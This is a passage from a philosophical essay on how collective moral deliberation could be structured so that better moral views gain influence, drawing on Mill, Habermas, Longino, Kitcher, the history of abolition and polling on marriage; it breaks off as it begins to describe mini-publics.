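# Designing collective moral deliberation so that better views gain influence over time

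## What it means for better moral views to gain influence

Collective moral deliberation is how a group, from a committee to a whole society, works out together what is right and wrong. The study of its design belongs to ethics and social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how social practices help or hinder people in forming true beliefs. The central question is whether a society can arrange its debates, institutions and experiments so that better moral views gain influence over time and worse ones lose it. Influence is how much a view or a person shapes what a group believes and does. People in the past agreed on many moral views that almost nobody now accepts, and people will probably come to reject some of today's views too.

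American opinion on marriage between Black and white people is a well-measured case. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of adults approved in 1958, when Gallup first asked. Approval was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. In 1978, 36% approved and 54% disapproved. A majority approved for the first time in 1997, and 94% approved in 2021. Generational replacement cannot explain all of this rise, so many individuals must have changed their minds. Americans aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval was above 64%, yet 91% of them approved in 2021.

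Few people now doubt that this was an improvement, but the polls don't show whether it was a dependable result of the way Americans argue, teach and legislate, or luck. Opinion can also reverse. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage was 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 65% in May 2026, with most of the fall among Republicans. Because support rose and then fell, American opinion moved the wrong way for part of the past thirty years, whichever side is right about same-sex marriage.

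To find out what would make such shifts follow the merits of the views, we can study how institutions help or hinder true moral belief. In 2002 the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that applied ethics should include this study, which he called social moral epistemology. Social epistemologists already compared how well trials discover the truth when opposing lawyers argue the case (adversarial trials) and when the judge leads the inquiry (inquisitorial trials). Buchanan wanted to assess institutions' effects on moral belief in the same way. A school system or a medical profession, for example, could be judged by the true moral beliefs it spreads and the false ones it sustains.

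The philosopher William MacAskill expects artificial intelligence to become far more capable than the best humans. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), he looks for something a society could aim at during that transition without settling on a final ideal. He observes that past utopias mostly look dystopian now, and that solving urgent problems one by one gives no way to rank them when many arrive together. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society is on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. Its possible features include "structuring collective deliberations so that better arguments and ideas win out over time". One version of viatopia is the long reflection, a stable period set aside for working out what a good society would be. MacAskill calls his list of features provisional, and the essay does not explain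 how to structure the deliberations.

MacAskill's version responds to a worry about lock-in, an event after which a society's values or institutions can no longer be revised. An example would be a world government that fixed an official morality and could silence every later dissenter. His list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures. A designer who accepts both demands has to make the rules of debate durable while leaving its conclusions open. Those rules may also rest on moral views that later generations would want to change.

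### Merit, belief, action and power

A moral view can be better than its rivals without being widely believed. People can believe it without acting on it, and it can prevail because its holders are powerful. The campaign against the British slave trade shows how large the gap between a view's merit and its influence can be. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how a small group of London activists began to organise in the late 1780s. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

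Disapproval of slavery was much older than the campaign against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his work on abolition, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out that American patriots and British politicians blamed each other for slavery in the 1770s, which makes sense only if both thought it was wrong. Yet very little changed in the short term. Brown is mainly interested in the gap between holding a view and feeling compelled to act on it. He compares eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with present attitudes to eating meat. He thinks people know that eating meat is cruel and carry on because that is what people do. If he is right about slavery, a programme that only spread correct moral beliefs would have achieved little in 1780, because the belief was already there.

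With interracial marriage, the law changed before majority opinion did. The Supreme Court struck down bans on it when about a fifth of the public approved, and most people did not approve until thirty years later. An institution can therefore put a better view into practice before most people hold it, though the same independence from public opinion would let a court impose a worse one.

British power did much to spread antislavery abroad. After 1815 Britain used diplomatic and military pressure to stop other countries' slave trades. The enslaved people of Haiti won their freedom by revolution, so Brown goes too far in holding that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a Crooked Timber post, objects that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* credits moral change with ending slavery and neglects revolution,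 war and the payments that bought off slaveowners. This is somewhat overstated, since Wyman-McCarthy quotes MacAskill giving enslaved rebels a share of the credit. But the objection still matters, because the British navy would have been just as effective in serving a bad cause, which makes the worldwide victory of antislavery poor evidence that good arguments tend to win.

Luck played a part too. Brown argues that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue by dividing the British elite, and that without it abolition would not have become political in the same way. He believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He also warns that such counterfactuals are difficult, and a single history cannot settle them. Still, if he is roughly right, a better view was available for generations and gained influence only when an unrelated conflict made it useful.

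A moral view can also gain believers partly because other people already hold it, even when no one offers an argument for it. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged everyday dilemmas from an online forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence, then did so again after seeing what share of forum users agreed with them, how certain each side was, or both. A control group did an unrelated task in between. No one saw any arguments. In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or lost confidence, compared with 15.9% among people who saw how opinion was divided. Confidence also rose more often in every group that saw forum users' opinions or certainty than in the control group. The dilemmas had no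 established correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes were improvements. Chen and colleagues note that the confidence of like-minded people may help a minority withstand majority pressure, but may equally protect a mistaken judgment from correction.

### Three readings of "better view"

Philosophers mean different things when they call one moral view better than another, so a design for deliberation can succeed by one definition and fail by another.

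On the truth reading, a better view is one closer to the moral truth. This is the natural reading for moral realists, who hold, as Eklund and Michaelson put it, that there are moral truths independent of anyone's mind or stance. A realist can say that slavery was wrong in 1700 even if everyone alive then approved of it. Success means more people come to believe what is true, and a society that reasoned carefully to a unanimous but false conclusion would have failed.

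Moral anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent moral truths. An anti-realist might hold that "slavery is wrong" expresses condemnation rather than describing a fact. People who hold this view can condemn slavery as fiercely as any realist, but they need another account of what makes a moral view better. There are two main candidates.

One standard for a better view is idealised reflection, or what a person would conclude with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. For example, a father might hit his children only because he believes that it makes them honest. If it doesn't, he would stop once he learned this, and he would consider his new view better than his old one. By this standard, deliberation succeeds when people's actual views move towards the views they would hold after such reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* records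 a standing objection that reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together, is morally conservative. People who begin with the prejudices of their time may end with a more consistent version of them.

The reflection reading also raises the question of whether ideal reflection would make people's moral views converge. Views converge when people who start from different ones come to hold the same one, as when a devout Quaker and a secular admirer of the Enlightenment both concluded that the slave trade must end. If ideal reflection would bring everyone to one view, a society has a single target to aim at. Otherwise, "better" may mean something different for each person. In either case, actual agreement doesn't prove that people have reached a better view. In 1958, for example, Americans almost unanimously opposed interracial marriage.

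The remaining candidate is the problem-solving reading, on which a better view is one that does more to solve the problems morality exists to solve. It draws on pragmatic naturalism, which treats moral knowledge mainly as knowing how to live well with others by settling issues together as they arise. For example, ending the bans on interracial marriage removed a source of conflict and suffering and took nothing of value from anyone else, so the new rule did its job better than the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the approach with being less open to the charge of conservatism, because it takes its examples from changes to the moral status quo, but doubts that its notion of truth is strong enough for genuine moral knowledge. The approach also has to settle whose problems count. Brown describes a "conspiracy of silence" around slavery in the British Empire, which suited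 everyone except the enslaved, so the people whose opinions carried weight saw no problem to solve.

The change in views on interracial marriage counts as an improvement on all three readings, so for many historical cases the choice between them makes no difference. The choice does matter for cases that are still open. Suppose that a society debated eating meat under fair conditions, decided permanently to continue, and was content with that decision. If morality exists to let human beings live together, this could count as a success on the problem-solving reading, but a realist who thinks that animal suffering matters in itself would call it a lasting failure.

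### Why morality is harder than forecasting

After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Moral deliberation has no agreed way to check answers like this. Two people may accept that the death penalty deters nobody and still disagree about it, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives competing explanations for why such disputes persist. There may be no moral facts to find. Or the facts may exist and people miss them, because they disagree about religion, psychology or economics, because self-interest or ideology distorts their judgment, or because moral facts are as complicated as the hardest scientific ones. Either way, a designer can't score the participants and give more say to those who did well without first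 taking a side in the dispute.

Feedback is any signal about whether a view was right that comes after people adopt it. A town that bans caning in its schools and then watches how pupils behave gets feedback on the claim that caning keeps order, but not on the claim that bad behaviour deserves pain. Feedback is also often slow. Almost four decades passed between Gallup's first question about interracial marriage and the first majority in favour, and by then many of the couples whom the old view had kept apart were old or dead.

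A further difficulty is that the people best placed to report a moral error may have no voice in the discussion. A bad weather forecast harms the people who relied on it, but a moral mistake often harms people whom the mistaken group never hears. Eighteenth-century Britons spoke of the slave colonies as lying "beyond the line", in a region where, as Wyman-McCarthy explains, moral standards were laxer and the violence was out of sight. Even the abolitionists, Brown says, did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted. Enslaved people could at least speak and rebel, whereas animals and people who do not yet exist cannot take part in the discussion at all.

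### How institutions keep moral errors alive

Buchanan's argument for social moral epistemology starts from how people apply moral principles. *Philosophy and public policy* (Buchanan 2009) mainly criticizes practical ethicists for concentrating on which principles are sound. People also need factual beliefs to apply a principle, and they take most of those beliefs on trust from parents, teachers, officials and experts. This trust is unavoidable, since nobody can check everything, but it leaves people open to manipulation. If every respected adult in town, including the doctor, teaches a child that members of some minority are dangerous and incapable of governing themselves, the child may grow up with a decent principle about protecting the innocent and use it to justify persecution. More teaching about principles would not help, because the fault lies in the child's factual beliefs and in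 the people the child learned to believe.

Buchanan concludes that ethics should pay more attention to how people form beliefs, and that both individuals and institutions need protective virtues, habits that guard against the more predictable ways false belief subverts morality. His modest aim is to make the most grievous wrongs rarer. Buchanan (2021) extends the argument in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it*, contending that people who understand justice, want it and have the political influence to pursue it can still prolong injustice because they overrate the progress already made or underrate what is possible. Buchanan (2025) extends it further in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs*, arguing that organisations can deserve blame for creating environments in which such beliefs take hold.

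This is encouraging for a designer. Factual claims about a minority's abilities or the effects of a law can mostly be checked against evidence, so a society could improve its moral views by correcting its facts, without first deciding between realism and anti-realism. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, the philosopher Rainer Forst (2021) doubts that facts and values separate so cleanly. He argues that someone who looks at serious discrimination and sees none has failed to understand what justice demands, and is not just misinformed. His example is a person who thinks formal rights are enough and ignores the conditions that prevent people from using them. Better statistics would not change that person's mind, because they may already know the figures and deny that they matter. Forst's point seems right for cases like this one but less convincing for the child in the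 town, who has had little chance to learn otherwise. If both kinds of case are common, correcting facts will remove some moral errors but not others.

Another objection is that this might not work in practice. In *Epistemic Inertia and Epistemic Isolationism*, Manson (2009) replied to Buchanan that beliefs have inertia. His most striking example is religious conviction, which he thinks poses a deep problem for a liberal programme like Buchanan's. He argues that philosophers show inertia too, in their stubborn belief that applying philosophy to practical affairs is improper, and that they are isolated because their arguments and conclusions have little effect on what anyone does. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo 2025) partly answers the charge of isolation. It argues that philosophers can help people choose between moral theories by developing an understanding of them,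 even if philosophers' own moral beliefs are no more reliable than other people's. This gives the public a reason to listen to philosophers, but it does not show that people will listen.

The history of abolition complicates what Manson says about religion. Quakers owned slaves from their first arrival in the Americas, but later did much to organise and energise the movement against the slave trade. Brown attributes the change partly to how they ran their religious life. They never developed a theological orthodoxy, and they gave dissenters more room than churches where a hierarchy controlled what members could say. When purists among them began to call slaveholding un-Quaker, other members could take up the idea, and it became a test of belonging.

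## The case for open contest between moral arguments

Because the Quakers let dissenters speak, a few members could attack slaveholding from inside the church until others took up the cause. Supporters of open contest would extend this freedom to everyone in a society, so that anyone may argue for or against any moral view and no authority decides beforehand which views deserve a hearing. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this arrangement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a government has no right to silence an opinion, even when the public wants it silenced.

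### Mill's argument

Mill considers what happens if the silenced opinion is true, if it is partly true, and if it is false.

If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. The censors will deny that it is true, but they could be wrong, and by stopping others from hearing it they treat their own certainty as a guarantee. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility. He objects to their settling the question for others without letting them hear the other side, not to their feeling sure.

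Mill argues that a government may act on an opinion that could be mistaken, but only because critics remain free to attack it. A parliament can outlaw slavery and still let people argue for slavery. Some censors object that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgments, so they may also ban a doctrine they honestly believe to be harmful. Mill answers by distinguishing between relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it and relying on it to prevent anyone from refuting it. Human judgment deserves trust because people can correct their errors, and they can't do so if nobody may point the errors out. Other censors say that an opinion is dangerous, whether or not it is false. Mill replies that people also disagree about which opinions are dangerous, so these censors are still claiming to be infallible when they judge an opinion's danger.

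Mill thinks it more common for each side to have part of the truth. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated Europeans admired it. Mill thinks Rousseau's opponents were closer to the truth overall, but that Rousseau noticed things they had missed, such as the worth of a simple life. A censor who correctly judged Rousseau to be mostly wrong, and suppressed his work, would also have suppressed what his opponents needed to learn.

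Even when the silenced opinion is wholly false, people who never hear it defended come to hold the true view as what Mill calls a "dead dogma", forgetting the reasons for it and eventually what it means. He observes that Christians sincerely say that the poor are blessed and that they should give away their coats, but look to their neighbours to see how far to act on these beliefs. The remedy is to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, since a teacher's summary leaves out most of its force.

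### Which steps hold for moral opinions

Mill tested his argument on belief in God and the accepted moral doctrines because he thought they were the hardest cases for it. The point about fallibility extends easily to these beliefs. An Athenian court executed Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill believes that the judges were sincere. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill admired more than almost any other ruler, persecuted Christians out of a sense of duty. Mill concludes that people make their most dreadful mistakes when they think an opinion wicked. Anti-realists can accept this step too, because people can be just as wrong about what they would believe after ideal reflection as about a mind-independent truth.

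Discussion may not correct moral errors, even when people are free to point them out. Mill says that wrong opinions gradually yield to fact and argument, and that discussion shows how to interpret experience. But people who agree on the facts can still disagree on moral questions such as the death penalty, so discussion might not change the bad first principles of someone whose views are consistent. Mill contrasts morals with geometry, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side. He estimates that in morals, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals. This is a good reason to listen to opponents, but it also makes it hard to tell when one side has won.

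Of Mill's arguments, the one about partial truth applies best to morality. His examples include property and equality, and liberty and discipline. A society can go wrong by taking any of these too far, on all three readings of "better view". The argument is much less convincing for slavery, since it is hard to say what truth the planters' case contained. But Mill claims only that mistaken opinions very commonly contain some truth, so he doesn't need to find any in theirs.

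Mill's point about dead dogma fits Brown's account of the 1770s, when people agreed that slavery was wrong but did very little about it. But it also seems to imply that a society should be glad to have a few defenders of slavery. Mill welcomes opponents where they exist, but he expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improves, and thinks this is good on balance. He suggests that teachers could replace the missing opponents with something like Socrates' questioning. If a classroom exercise can replace real opponents, the danger of dead dogma is a weak reason to tolerate views that everyone rightly rejects, and Mill has to rely instead on his argument that censors are fallible.

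### From Milton to the marketplace of ideas

Two centuries before Mill, the poet John Milton attacked a parliamentary order requiring official approval before anyone could print a book. In *Areopagitica* (1644), he asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" But he would not tolerate Catholicism or anything "evil absolutely either against faith or manners", exceptions that cover many of the moral opinions Mill wanted to protect. By 1649, as the American free-speech organisation FIRE points out, Milton held a government post that involved censoring books before publication.

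The comparison with a market came later. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and others over wartime leaflets. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that the best test of a thought's truth is its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Justice William O. Douglas wrote of the "market place of ideas" in a 1953 opinion. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court cited Mill and Milton for the claim that even false statements can contribute to public debate. According to Teaching American History's *Abrams v. United States*, the market metaphor has dominated the Court's understanding of free speech since Holmes.

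Holmes's test differs from anything in Mill, who thought that a majority could be wrong for centuries. If acceptance is the test of truth, opponents of interracial marriage were right in 1958 and wrong by 2021. But Holmes may have meant only that governments have no better test, since he went on to call the Constitution an experiment and to say that people must act on imperfect knowledge.

The market analogy also misleads about how people discover their mistakes. Someone who buys a bad kettle soon notices, bears the cost and chooses another brand. People who hold a bad moral view often suffer no harm from it, so they may never notice the mistake. Sellers do well by giving customers what they want, which may not be the truth, and richer customers have more influence. A shopper also usually picks one product, whereas Mill hoped people would combine what was right in rival opinions.

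### How a small advantage could add up

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a better reason to expect progress. He calls a method of winning disputes symmetric if it works equally well for either side. Violence is symmetric because bad people's punches hurt as much as good people's. Moving documentaries are symmetric too, because a health agency can make one about a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can make one about a patient saved by tobacco-funded research. A side that relies on such methods wins about half the time, by luck. Reasoned argument is asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can offer stronger evidence and more compelling moral principles. This advantage may be slight, but Alexander expects it to build up over time while the effects of the other methods cancel out.

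For example, suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 hold the better of two moral views. In each round, everyone pairs up at random, and in each pair that disagrees, one person converts the other. The better view wins each disagreement with probability p. If x is the share of the town that holds it, then x changes by an average of (2p − 1) × x × (1 − x) per round.

Let p be 51%. In the first round, about 90 pairs disagree and the better view gains a net two people or so, which is barely noticeable. But half the town holds it after roughly 110 rounds, and 90% after roughly 220. Real arguments seldom convert anyone. If only one disagreement in twenty changed someone's mind, reaching 90% would take about 4,400 rounds, or 85 years of weekly arguments.

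If p is 50%, the formula gives zero for every x. The number of people holding each view still drifts by chance until one view takes over, but the better view's chance of taking over is no greater than its starting share. The table gives the probability that the better view eventually wins over the whole town.

| Chance of winning each disagreement | Starting with 100 supporters | Starting with 1 supporter |
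|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 49% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An edge of one percentage point does not require people to be very rational. Suppose that charm, money or chance settles nine disagreements out of ten, without favouring either view. Suppose also that reasons settle the tenth, and favour the better view 60% of the time. The better view then wins 51% of disagreements overall.

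However, this depends heavily on the other methods being neutral. If the better view wins only 48% of the disagreements that reasons don't settle, its overall rate falls to 49.2% and it almost certainly dies out. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, records Davis Kingsley's warning that some methods favour the worse side. Money is a likely example, since slaveowners have more of it than slaves in a dispute about slavery. Alexander's estimate that each side wins about half the time may be reasonable for American parties with similar budgets, but it is a poor guide to disputes in which one side profits from the practice in dispute.

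It is also uncertain whether argument favours better moral views at all. Alexander writes that logic, done properly, can only prove true things, but this holds only if the premises are true. A persecutor can reason perfectly from the premise that heretics deserve death. On the truth reading, argument favours better views only if people find true moral premises at least slightly more compelling than false ones. The advantage is easier to explain on the reflection reading, because good arguments supply some of the information and consistency that define ideal reflection. On the problem-solving reading, the advantage depends on whether the people with the problem can take part.

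### What an open contest requires

Dissenters have to be safe, and the law alone cannot protect them. Mill thought that social stigma silenced more people in England than the courts did. People with independent incomes could risk being unpopular, but anyone who needed an employer's goodwill could not, and he considered losing one's livelihood as effective a threat as prison. He also noticed that insults from the majority frighten people out of joining a minority or even listening to it, whereas a minority that insults the majority only hurts its own cause. At the end of the chapter, he concluded that it matters more to restrain abuse of unpopular opinions than abuse of popular ones, but he left this to public opinion rather than law. That is a weak safeguard, because the same public is the source of the stigma.

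Open contest also requires listeners who can change their minds. Mill expected free discussion to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". He admits that it often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. Alexander, by contrast, wants to change the minds of the people in the debate. He sets five conditions: they talk directly to each other, both want to be there, they respect each other and admit that they might be wrong, they have no audience to impress, and they keep to an agreed question. A televised quarrel fails nearly all of these conditions, but it could still serve Mill's purpose if undecided viewers heard both sides.

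Finally, people have to hear opposing cases repeatedly. Alexander says that no single conversation ever changed his mind on a subject, and he compares the process to months of psychotherapy. When he argued against Donald Trump on his blog in 2016, several Trump supporters wrote that he had moved them a little without changing their vote. People who comment on a blog are not typical voters, but small shifts like these are what we would expect if the argument is right. He thinks that debate of this kind hardly took place during that election, so nobody can say that it failed. This is a fair defence, but if proper debate is that rare, an advantage that needs thousands of exchanges will take a very long time to build up.

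### Objections and replies

Mill himself raised the objection that truth has no built-in advantage. He called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and counted at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation before Luther, all of which the authorities put down. Milton, despite his confidence in truth, conceded that it often looks less plausible than error at first. Mill replied that people can suppress a true opinion many times, but others will keep rediscovering it until it appears at a favourable moment and grows too strong to suppress.

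In the town example, a lone supporter of the better view with a 51% edge wins over the town only 3.9% of the time, but if twenty such people appear one after another, each starting afresh, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Without the edge, that chance falls to about 2%, and supporters of a false view would do equally well. Mill's reply therefore assumes that true opinions either persuade better or reappear more often than false ones. True opinions about scientific facts plausibly do reappear more often, because the evidence is still there for the next person to find. Something similar may hold for moral views when a practice has victims who keep protesting, as enslaved people did by rebelling, but this would not help victims who cannot protest.

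A different worry is that people often don't want the truth. In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) argues that many people want to believe certain things because the beliefs bring them comfort or standing in their group. They can't just decide to believe these things, because they need reasons that look good enough. Writers and broadcasters therefore compete to supply the reasons, and audiences reward them with money, attention and prestige. The reasons need not include any falsehoods, since carefully selected facts work just as well. In one study that Williams cites, the political slant of American newspapers followed their readers' views rather than their owners'. In another, partisans were willing to pay to avoid hearing the other side.

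If Williams is right, open contest can make matters worse by producing better excuses for comforting beliefs. Criticism of such a belief raises the demand for answers, which attracts more skilful people to supply them. A planter who wanted to think himself decent would have had little use for a defence of slavery until abolitionists attacked it.

The same article offers some support for open contest. People's need for reasons limits what they can go on believing, and Williams cites experimental evidence of a tipping point at which people give up a belief they like because the evidence against it has become overwhelming. Critics who keep adding evidence may eventually push them past it. Williams calls his own account speculative and draws his examples mainly from American political media. Alexander adds that anyone who thinks facts and logic never persuade people should wonder how they reached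 that conclusion themselves. This shows that argument sometimes works, but not that it works often enough to outweigh the trade in excuses. The tipping point is also likely to be harder to reach in moral disputes than in factual ones, because a person can accept all the evidence and deny that it matters.

Some of those with the most at stake never get a hearing. A legal right to publish did little for an enslaved person whom the law kept from reading, and it does nothing for an animal. Mill asks for more than freedom from censorship. He says that truth has a chance only if every side finds advocates who can make people listen, and that a minority opinion deserves active encouragement when it represents "neglected interests". Others can speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, as the abolitionists did, but they may misjudge those interests.

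A society that took Mill's standard seriously would have to provide some of the advocates itself. Mill mentions a precedent in the Catholic Church, which would not declare anyone a saint until it had heard a "devil's advocate" argue against it. A legislature could appoint someone to argue for animals or for future generations before it votes. But it would have to decide which neglected interests deserve an advocate, and it could be as wrong about that moral question as a censor could be.

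## The case for discussion among equals under fair rules

Free speech lets people criticize a moral view but does not require anyone to answer them. In 1780, for example, a pamphleteer could attack slavery in print, and the planters could ignore him. Several philosophers have therefore proposed rules for discussion under which everyone affected by a moral rule takes part on equal terms and participants must respond to one another. Some go further than Mill and hold that a moral view is better because people would reach it in such a discussion.

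### Habermas on what arguing presupposes

The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed discourse ethics, which starts from what people assume when they argue in earnest. They assume that they are using words in the same way, that nobody is suppressing a relevant argument, that only the better argument will persuade them, and that everyone present cares about finding it. They also assume that anyone able to speak may join in, raise a topic, question a claim or express a need. Real arguments fall short of this, but Habermas thinks that people who drop these assumptions are no longer arguing. If a village council claimed to have shown that its new grazing rule was fair, but added that it had kept the shepherds out of the meeting because they would have objected, the admission would undermine the claim.

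Habermas believes that these assumptions already contain a moral principle. Anyone who defends a norm as right claims that it deserves everyone's agreement. If nobody may shut out a person or a need, and only reasons may move people, then a norm that some of them have good reason to refuse cannot earn that agreement. He calls the result the principle of universalisation. A norm is valid only if it meets both of these requirements:

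1. Everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm is likely to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests.
2. They prefer these consequences to those of the known alternatives.

A rule might require grown children to care for their ageing parents at home. If everyone followed it, one side effect might be that daughters did most of the caring and gave up paid work. The rule fails if the daughters cannot accept this, or if people would prefer an alternative such as public care funded by all taxpayers.

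Immanuel Kant asked each person to work out alone whether a rule could hold for everyone. Habermas thinks this is unreliable, because a son might sincerely imagine that his sisters are happy with the arrangement. He therefore adds that a norm can claim validity only if everyone affected approves it, or could approve it, as a participant in a practical discussion. In his view, a norm's rightness consists in deserving everyone's acceptance under these conditions, and there is no moral fact outside the discussion for it to match. His account is a collective version of the reflection reading of "better view".

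Critics have long doubted that the rules of argument can justify moral rules for the rest of life. A slaveowner could treat an enslaved man as an equal during a debate and still own him afterwards. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a student of Habermas, started from similar presuppositions but concluded that people own themselves and have a strict right to private property, a view far from Habermas's egalitarian politics. If the presuppositions of argument can lead to such different moralities, they probably determine less about morality than either man thought.

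The principle is also very demanding. Perhaps no rule on abortion could be acceptable to everyone affected, yet a country has to have some law on it. Habermas later applied his theory to legislation in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) and accepted majority decisions as long as the losing side can reopen the argument.

### Longino's four conditions

The American philosopher Helen Longino asked a similar question about science. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argued that background assumptions shape what scientists take their data to show, and that people seldom notice their own assumptions, so others have to point them out. She gave four conditions under which such criticism is effective. These conditions also apply quite well to moral disputes, such as one about a school that canes its pupils.

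Critics need recognised public places to object, and these must matter as much as the places where people make the original claims. If a school's governors set the rules at meetings that pupils and parents cannot attend, a letter to the local newspaper would not be enough.

There must also be uptake of criticism, which Mill's freedom of the press does not secure. The governors have to answer the objections or change the policy, and over time their views should shift in response to what they hear.

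Longino's condition of shared standards gives critics something to appeal to. Both sides at the school may agree that claims about good order need evidence and that the same offence should bring the same punishment. If a parent then shows that teachers cane poorer boys more often for the same offences, the school's defenders have to answer by standards they already accept. The standards are open to criticism too, though not all at once.

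Finally, she asks for tempered equality of intellectual authority. The head teacher's rank and a donor's money should give their arguments no extra weight. The equality is tempered because people know different things. A doctor's opinion deserves more weight on injuries, and a pupil's on how fear of the cane affects a lesson.

Of Longino's conditions, shared standards are the hardest to find in ethics. Parents who disagree about whether bad behaviour deserves pain may have no common standard to appeal to. Her conditions would do more against the factual errors that worry Buchanan, because critics can point to evidence against those errors.

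### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Philip Kitcher, the leading pragmatic naturalist, gives conversation a larger role. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he describes an ideal conversation among everyone the outcome might affect, in which all participants have the best factual information and treat one another with sympathy and as equals. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) likens it to a well-run meeting. Someone who wants relief from a situation puts it on the agenda. If the participants decide it is an urgent problem, they propose responses and try them out. They close the item when everyone affected would endorse one of the responses under the same ideal conditions.

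In a discussion of the American bans on interracial marriage, a couple whom the law kept apart would raise the problem, and someone would propose ending the bans. White parents who objected would also take part, but with accurate information and some sympathy for the couple, they would presumably change their minds. For Kitcher, ending the bans is progress if it "would be retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions", meaning that later rounds of the same conversation would never reverse it.

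The ideal conversation can be read in two ways, which correspond to the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedures. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever the jury decides, and even a fair trial sometimes gets it wrong. A fair lottery is a pure procedure, because nobody deserves the prize beforehand and the winner is entitled to it only because the draw was fair. If the ideal conversation is like a trial, it helps people find changes that are improvements anyway. If it is like a lottery, a change is an improvement because the conversation produced it. Kitcher seems to intend the lottery version, which has the great advantage that a society could tell whether it was making progress by examining how it argues, without first knowing the moral truth.

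Kitcher bases his account of the ideal conversation on history. He takes the movements against slavery, for women's equality and for gay rights as clear cases of progress, and looks for what they had in common at their best. This looks circular, because he uses his moral views to choose the cases, draws a procedure from them, and then uses the procedure to define progress. A defender of racial hierarchy could choose other cases and arrive at a different procedure. Kitcher's defenders can reply that philosophers of science also start with clear successes and infer good method from them. That is a reasonable way to start, but successful predictions can later show that a scientific method works, and Kitcher's method has no comparable test. His cases also fit the model loosely. Haitian rebels and the British navy did a good deal to end slavery, and they used force rather than conversation.

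The conditions are circular in a second way, since equality and sympathy are themselves moral values. Someone who believes in caste will reject the conversation before it begins. Kitcher answers that ethics arose to remedy the trouble that people's limited responsiveness to one another caused in early human groups, and that people still need the remedy. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that this answer faces a dilemma. If the point is that everyone's life goes more smoothly, Kitcher has given a prudential reason for holding the conversation, not a moral one. If responsiveness to others is good in itself, he is relying on a moral standard from outside the conversation, which makes the conversation a kind of trial after all. The article leaves open whether another version of the theory could escape the dilemma.

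A designer can accept the trial version. It drops the claim that conversation defines progress, and it needs evidence that such conversations tend to reach better views. But the conditions still make sense, because ignorance, contempt and the absence of the people who have the problem are known causes of moral error.

### People and animals who cannot take part

Sometimes people with a problem do not complain about it. Kitcher calls it "false consciousness" when a society reserves certain ways of life for one group and members of the excluded group accept this. If women have learned to think universities are not for them, nobody raises the matter, and sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time even when no one objects. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that the lottery version cannot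 explain why they should, because on that version nothing is wrong until somebody raises a problem. The trial version explains it easily, since the wrong may have caused the silence.

The sisters could tell their brother that he was wrong about them, but animals and future people cannot complain. A researcher can let a hen choose between two kinds of floor, but cannot ask her whether she accepts that people will eat her. We cannot get even that much evidence from future people. Anyone who speaks for animals or future people has to imagine what they would accept, and this is the solitary exercise that Habermas wanted to replace.

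It is also unclear who counts as affected. Kitcher deals with this only briefly, in an earlier book. People who think that hens matter morally will want someone to speak for the hens, while people who think otherwise will not notice that anyone is missing. Abortion is harder still, because many of its opponents regard the fetus as the one most affected, and many supporters of legal abortion deny that it counts as an affected party. The organisers of a discussion about abortion have to decide whom to include before it starts, so they cannot leave this question to the participants.

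### How a mini-public works

Millions of people cannot all talk with one another, so a mini-public is meant to approximate that conversation with a small group of citizens chosen by lot. Organisers typically invite people at random, then draw a group from those who accept so that it resembles the population in age, sex, region and perhaps social class. The lottery gives ordinary people places that would otherwise go to politicians and campaigners.

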